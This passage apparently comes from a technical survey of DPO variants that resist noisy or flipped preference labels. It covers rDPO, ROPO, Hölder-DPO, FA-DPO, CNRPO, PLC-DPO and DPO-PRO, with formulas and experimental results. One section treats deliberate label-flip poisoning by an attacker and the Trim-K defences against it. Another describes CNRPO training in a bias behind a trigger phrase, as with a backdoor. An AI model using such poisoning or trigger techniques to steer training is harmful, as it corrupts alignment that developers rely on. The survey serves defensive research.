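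The table shows what each method learns when 80 percent of people prefer a response and 20 percent of labels flip, so 68 percent of recorded labels favor it. The margins are for β = 0.1.

| Assumed flip rate | rDPO: learned preference | rDPO: target margin | Label smoothing: learned preference | Label smoothing: target margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.68 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 9.7 | 0.64 | 5.9 |
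| 0.2 (correct) | 0.80 | 13.9 | 0.61 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| 0.35 | above 1 | none | 0.55 | 2.2 |

For rDPO, the learned preference is (0.68 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the guessed label error rate. It is safer to guess too low, which corrects only part of the shrinkage, than too high, which exaggerates the preference. If the guess is 0.32 or higher, there is no finite target.

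Even when ε is correct, the push on a single pair never falls below βε/(1 − 2ε), however large the margin becomes. At ε = 0.4 that minimum is 2β, twice the maximum push in ordinary DPO. Wrong labels get the same extra push as correct ones, so the method relies on similar pairs with correct labels to cancel the effect of the wrong ones. A model that memorizes individual pairs will follow the wrong labels too.

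In the movie-review experiment described earlier, rDPO kept the average sentiment score at 0.99 despite the flipped labels, while label smoothing scored 0.83, even lower than ordinary DPO. The researchers had flipped the labels themselves, so they knew the error rate. They didn't know the rate in Anthropic's dialogue data, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 7B, rDPO then improved the starting model's win rate by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for DPO and 39 percent for label smoothing.

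Liang and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, rDPO's win rate was 83.2 percent and DPO's was 82.7 percent. Without added flips, rDPO had a lower win rate than DPO, 87.0 percent compared with 90.6 percent.

### When the rate is unknown

Some losses make the flip rate irrelevant. Suppose the losses for a pair's two possible labels always add up to a constant c. If a fraction ε of labels flip, the average loss is

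(1 − ε)T + ε(c − T) = (1 − 2ε)T + εc.

For any ε below one half, this is lowest at the same policy as T, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. DPO's loss lacks this property because the sum of its two values grows with the margin. The simplest loss that has it is 1 − p, where p = σ(βm) is the policy's preference probability for the recorded winner. Three methods, each derived differently, use this property fully or in part.

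ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, adds this simple loss to DPO's. Apart from a constant factor, it trains on

ℓ + α(1 − p),

with α = 14 in the main experiments. The second term is bounded, but the DPO term isn't, so flipped labels keep some influence.

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, changes how the losses in a batch combine. It trains on

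−β′ log(average of p^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a new setting, separate from the KL coefficient. At the default β′ = 1, this is lowest when the average of 1 − p is lowest, so apart from the effects of batching, Dr. DPO has the same goal as ROPO's bounded term. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case, but the formula is optimistic: it gives more weight to pairs whose labels the policy already agrees with.

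Hölder-DPO comes from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. It averages

γp^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)p^γ

over the pairs. At the default γ = 2 this is 2p³ − 3p², which adds up to −1 over the two possible labels.

These losses treat a surprising label very differently than DPO does. The table shows how strongly each method pushes toward the recorded winner, as a multiple of its push at p = 0.5.

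| Policy's probability for the recorded winner, p | DPO | rDPO (ε = 0.2) | ROPO (α = 14) | Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Statisticians call an estimator redescending if the influence of an extreme outlier falls to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and state that earlier variants of DPO, including Dr. DPO, lack it. However, Wu and colleagues' weighting formula implies that Dr. DPO's push also vanishes as p approaches zero, so the two methods appear to differ in how quickly the push vanishes.

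After each round of training, ROPO also drops the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new responses to each dropped pair's prompt, and ROPO adds a pair that ranks one of the original responses above a new one. When Liang and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels on Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate with Mistral 7B fell from 63.0 to 49.6 percent, while ROPO's fell only from 79.0 to 75.8 percent.

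The ROPO paper attributes the method's 16-point lead on summarization, where no labels were deliberately flipped, to errors in the original labels. The pairs that ROPO adds to the training data could also explain the lead, because they train the model to favor the dataset's summaries over its own, and the judge compared each model's output with summaries from the same dataset. On UltraFeedback, the lead was half a point with no labels deliberately flipped and five points with 40 percent flipped. Most of those five points came from ROPO's loss function, which alone raised the win rate from 82.7 to 86.3 percent. Filtering the data raised it to 88.1 percent, and adding the new pairs lowered it slightly.

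ROPO's main weakness is that it filters out a fixed share of the pairs. If 40 percent of the pairs are mislabeled, removing 20 percent of the pairs still leaves a quarter of the rest mislabeled, even if the filter removes only mislabeled pairs. If all the labels are correct, the same filter discards a fifth of the good data.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. With 40 percent of the training labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.1 for rDPO and 55.2 for DPO. The win rates differed more, at 61.7 percent for Dr. DPO and 49.0 for DPO. But Dr. DPO's win rate was only 56.7 percent without added flips. Adding errors shouldn't improve a model, so chance probably explains part of Dr. DPO's large lead on the noisy data. The best β′ fell as noise increased, so a developer may still have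 to tune it without knowing the flip rate.

### Finding the wrong labels

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. It assumes that the correct policy would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. If so, those labels have almost no effect on training, and the policy fits only the clean fraction of the data. A closed-form formula estimates the size of that fraction from the trained policy's probabilities. The developer then flags the pairs whose labels the trained policy gives the lowest probability, up to the estimated number of errors.

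Fujisawa and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pairs of movie reviews. The estimated flip rate was accurate until about 20 percent of labels were flipped, then rose too slowly. With 40 percent flipped and γ = 2, the estimate was 24 percent, and 93 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. Removing them would leave about 7,600 pairs, roughly 24 percent of them still mislabeled. With γ = 6, the estimate rose to 41 percent, and 83 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. Removing those would lower the remaining error rate to about 10 percent but would also discard nearly 700 correctly labeled pairs. A developer who doesn't know the true flip rate can't tell which γ gives the better estimate.

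Hölder-DPO also did well as a method for training larger models. When 40 percent of the labels in a set of multilingual conversations were flipped, the 12-billion-parameter NeMo model trained with Hölder-DPO reached a win rate of 64.7 percent, compared with 62.0 percent with Dr. DPO and 60.2 percent with DPO.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, with no labels deliberately flipped, Hölder-DPO estimated that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs and then training with ordinary DPO gave a higher win rate than training with Hölder-DPO on all the pairs. Many of the removed pairs came from prompts that a model should refuse, where both responses gave the requested information. Neither response was acceptable, so those labels aren't clearly reversed. The 25 percent is therefore better read as the share of pairs that don't fit the rest of the data than as the share of labels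 that are reversed.

### When errors depend on the pair

Because real flip rates differ between pairs, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a flip probability e for each pair. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the loss

−log((1 − e)p + e(1 − p)).

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for a flip with probability e. At e = 0 the loss is the same as DPO's, at 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 training favors the response recorded as the loser. If the values of e are right, the best policy is the same as with clean labels. When e is below 0.5, the loss also can't exceed −log e, so it doesn't push the policy without limit as rDPO does.

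A logistic regression predicts e from the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities under the policy and their implied scores. After a warm-up that fits the regression, training alternates between the regression and the policy. With 20 percent of labels flipped, accuracy on one dataset was 97 to 99 percent with the warm-up and 77 to 85 percent without it.

In the main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from UltraFeedback with 40 percent of the labels flipped.

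| Training method | Accuracy on clean test pairs (%) | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 51.9 | 64.4 |
| rDPO | 47.7 | 57.8 |
| Label smoothing | 53.9 | 67.1 |
| ROPO | 54.1 | 67.3 |
| FA-DPO | 70.8 | 69.8 |

With these flips, rDPO did worse than no correction. FA-DPO's lead in accuracy is much larger than its lead in win rate, but the way Xu and colleagues created the errors probably inflates the accuracy lead. They flipped a label whenever the output of a logistic model, which used the same kind of features as FA-DPO, exceeded 0.8. The errors therefore followed a rule that FA-DPO could learn almost exactly, and human mistakes are unlikely to be so regular. Although FA-DPO had only the length features in this test, its predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones.

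FA-DPO also can't represent a preference for longer answers. Its features stay the same when the winner and loser swap places, so it can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ, but not that the errors favor the longer answer.

*One Goal, Many Challenges* deals with errors that have a direction. It treats the recorded labels as a mixture, in which some follow the preference the developer wants and others follow a known bias, such as a liking for length. The developer needs a small extra dataset for each bias, in which that bias is especially common. The first stage of training teaches the model to show the bias whenever the prompt contains a special trigger phrase, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor. The second stage uses the loss

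−log σ(γh(x) − βh₀(x) + αh(x + trigger)).

Here h is the log-odds of writing the recorded winner rather than the loser, h₀ is the same quantity for the reference policy, and γ, β and α are weights. Training treats the last term as fixed. If a long response won and the biased version of the model strongly favors it, that term is large, so the loss is already low and the label has little effect. The label has a stronger effect when a short response won despite the bias. With several biases, the loss has one such term for each.

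One test of Content-Aware Noise-Resilient Preference Optimization (CNRPO) trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback with a length bias in 30 percent of the data. CNRPO produced the shortest answers, averaging 363 tokens, and had a win rate of 48.9 percent. DPO averaged 407 tokens and won 36.2 percent, while rDPO averaged 450 tokens and won 57.0 percent. The win rates come from only 150 prompts and aren't corrected for length, so rDPO's lead may partly reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. The evidence is clearer for harmfulness. With bias in 10 percent of the labels, CNRPO scored 2.7, compared with 3.6 for both DPO and rDPO (lower is better).

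CNRPO can correct only the biases that the developer has thought of and collected examples for. Those examples also define what counts as a bias. If many users want detailed answers, using examples in which the longer answer wins will make the method discount a real preference.

### Pairs with no clear winner

In some pairs neither response is better, so neither the recorded label nor its reverse is worth learning. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), short for posterior label correction DPO, sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied during training. It computes a score z for each pair by subtracting a running average over recent batches from the pair's βm and dividing by the running standard deviation. A high z counts as evidence that the label is correct, a strongly negative z that it is flipped, and a z near zero that the pair is a tie.

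These scores become three weights that add up to 1. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms: ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and log(1 + e^(β|m|)), which pulls the margin m back to zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually adds the correction, which is stronger for pairs where one of the three weights dominates.

Over 57 combinations of model, training dataset and test, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5 percent of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5 percent. The results varied widely. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, PLC-DPO won 65.4 percent on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, but with the 1.5-billion-parameter version it won only 45.8 percent on those prompts and 42.5 percent on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the larger model's responses on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO and ROPO were nearly level, at 56.8 and 56.5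 percent.

Even when every label is correct, the running average can cause the method to train partly in the wrong direction on pairs that are harder than average. Suppose recent pairs have an average βm of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A pair at 0.5 then has z = −1.5, which the method counts as evidence of a flip, although the policy gives its label a probability of 0.62. The method also infers ties from the policy's margin, which is small both for equally good responses and for differences that the policy hasn't learned yet. If several people voted on a pair, an even split is better evidence of a tie.

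### When the vote share itself is uncertain

To allow for the sampling error in a small panel's vote share, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes DPO-PRO, which trains against the least favorable label within a range around the recorded one. For a label q, the range is

q ± √(ρq(1 − q)),

where ρ sets its width. With M votes, ρ = 1/M makes the range one standard error on each side. Moving the label by some amount changes the conservative DPO loss by that amount times βm, so the worst case has a simple form. It is the ordinary soft-label loss plus

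β|m| × √(ρq(1 − q)).

The extra term penalizes large margins, most strongly when the vote is close. With five votes, ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a 3–2 split gives a range of 0.38 to 0.82. This range includes 0.5, so the target margin is zero. For a 4–1 split, training targets the lower end of the range, 0.62, which cuts the target margin from 13.9 to 4.9.

For a 5–0 vote, the range has no width, so DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO in the case where overconfidence does the most damage. Adding one imaginary vote to each side before calculating the range would fix this. The label would then be 0.86, the lower end of its range 0.70, and the target margin 8.5. In tests on alignment benchmarks and a public-health task, DPO-PRO was more robust to noisy preferences than other variants of DPO. However, it guards against errors from small samples, and a bias shared by most of the panel can easily cause an error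 larger than the range allows for.

### Deliberate flips

Someone who wants to steer a model can flip the labels that matter most rather than random ones. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who can flip at most K labels. They assume a log-linear policy, so flipping a label changes the pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' fixed features. This change doesn't depend on the policy's current parameters or on which response the label favors, so the developer can calculate it before training.

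Yang and colleagues' Trim-K method removes the K pairs whose flips would do the most damage, without guessing which labels the attacker changed. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those pairs less weight. For any choice of up to K flips, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can move from that of ordinary DPO on clean data. If training also stays in a bounded region, the parameters stay within a fixed distance of those that clean training would give, however long training runs.

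The limit has two parts. The first covers flips among the remaining pairs and depends on the most damaging pair still in the data. The second covers the removal of good data. The general bound on the second part includes the combined impact of all the removed pairs, which is already the most that K flips could do to ordinary DPO, so the bound alone doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Trimming helps if the removed pairs would have moved the policy in much the same direction as the rest, because little is then lost without them. In experiments on three public datasets, it helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs. The developer also has to supply a maximum for K, and if nobody has attacked the data, setting it above zero removes good pairs for no benefit.

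### When a correct label looks wrong

Most of these methods treat a label as suspicious when it conflicts with the preference implied by the policy. At the start of training, every pair has the same DPO loss, 0.693, because the policy still equals the reference policy. Later differences in loss reflect what the policy has learned from the other pairs. A high loss therefore means that the label conflicts with the rest of the dataset or that the pair is difficult for the model.

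Suppose most pairs in a set of arithmetic problems favor the longer, more detailed solution. In one pair, the detailed solution contains a mistake, and a careful annotator chooses the short, correct one. The policy gives that label a probability of 0.05. Dr. DPO then reduces the label's effect on training to about a fifth of what it would be at a probability of 0.5. Hölder-DPO reduces it to a twenty-fifth, even though this is the pair that could teach the model to check the arithmetic.

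Sincere minority preferences have the same problem for a different reason. As with RE-PO, a 60–40 vote looks the same as a unanimous preference with 40 percent of the labels flipped, so a loss that cancels the flips also cancels the minority. Given enough training, it pushes the policy toward certainty in the majority's choice. ROPO's DPO term softens this effect, but not by much. With α = 14, the majority's choice in a 60–40 vote has a target probability of 0.88. Liang and colleagues say they keep the term partly to avoid discriminating against minorities.

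Liang and colleagues' analysis of filtering defines a clean label as one that agrees with the majority, so it counts every minority vote as noise. Even by that definition, DPO's loss is a poor filter for close votes. With a 60–40 preference and 30 percent of labels flipped, the ideal policy gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.54, so a policy that is off by 0.04 or more may rank the two labels in the wrong order. In a test on summaries, 34 percent of the pairs with the highest DPO loss had flipped labels, compared with 60 percent for ROPO's loss, which means that four in ten of the pairs ROPO marked for removal still had their original labels.

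Filtering can make a systematic error worse. In the earlier example, 60 percent of people preferred the short response, but it received 48 percent of the votes because some annotators always picked the longer one. A filter trained on those votes would discard honest votes for the short response first.

Before deleting flagged pairs, a developer can send a random sample of them to a new panel, along with some unflagged pairs for comparison. If the panel clearly reverses the recorded label, that label was probably wrong. If the panel confirms the label, the pair was merely hard for the model. If the vote splits again, the choice is probably close or contested, and the vote share is a better label than either answer. The new panel needs clear guidelines and different people, because annotators with the same bias would confirm the same mistakes.

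### Choosing a method

The table assumes that the developer has already decided whether the pairs have correct answers or record people's tastes.

| What the developer knows about the errors | Data needed | Method | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips at a known rate | An expert-checked sample to measure the rate | rDPO | Too high an estimate exaggerates preferences |
| Random flips at an unknown rate, on questions with correct answers | One label per pair | Dr. DPO or ROPO | Hard but correct labels lose influence |
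| Some labels are wrong, and people can recheck them | One label per pair and a budget for rechecking | Hölder-DPO to flag pairs, then ordinary DPO | Flagged pairs may be unusual, not wrong |
| Errors are more common on certain kinds of pair | Features that predict the errors | FA-DPO | Human errors may not follow the features |
| Errors favor a known quality, such as length | Extra examples of each bias | CNRPO | A real preference may count as a bias |
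| Many pairs have no clear winner | One label per pair | PLC-DPO | Pairs that are harder than average may look flipped |
| Panels are small | Several votes per pair | DPO-PRO with smoothed vote shares | It doesn't correct a bias that the panel shares |
| Some annotators are less reliable than others | Annotator identities | RGPO or RE-PO | People with unusual tastes may look unreliable |
| Somebody may have flipped labels on purpose | An upper limit on the number of flips | Trim-K or Soft-Trim-K | Removing good pairs biases training |
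| People sincerely disagree, and errors are rare | Several votes per pair | Conservative DPO on the vote shares, with no filter | A few real errors remain |
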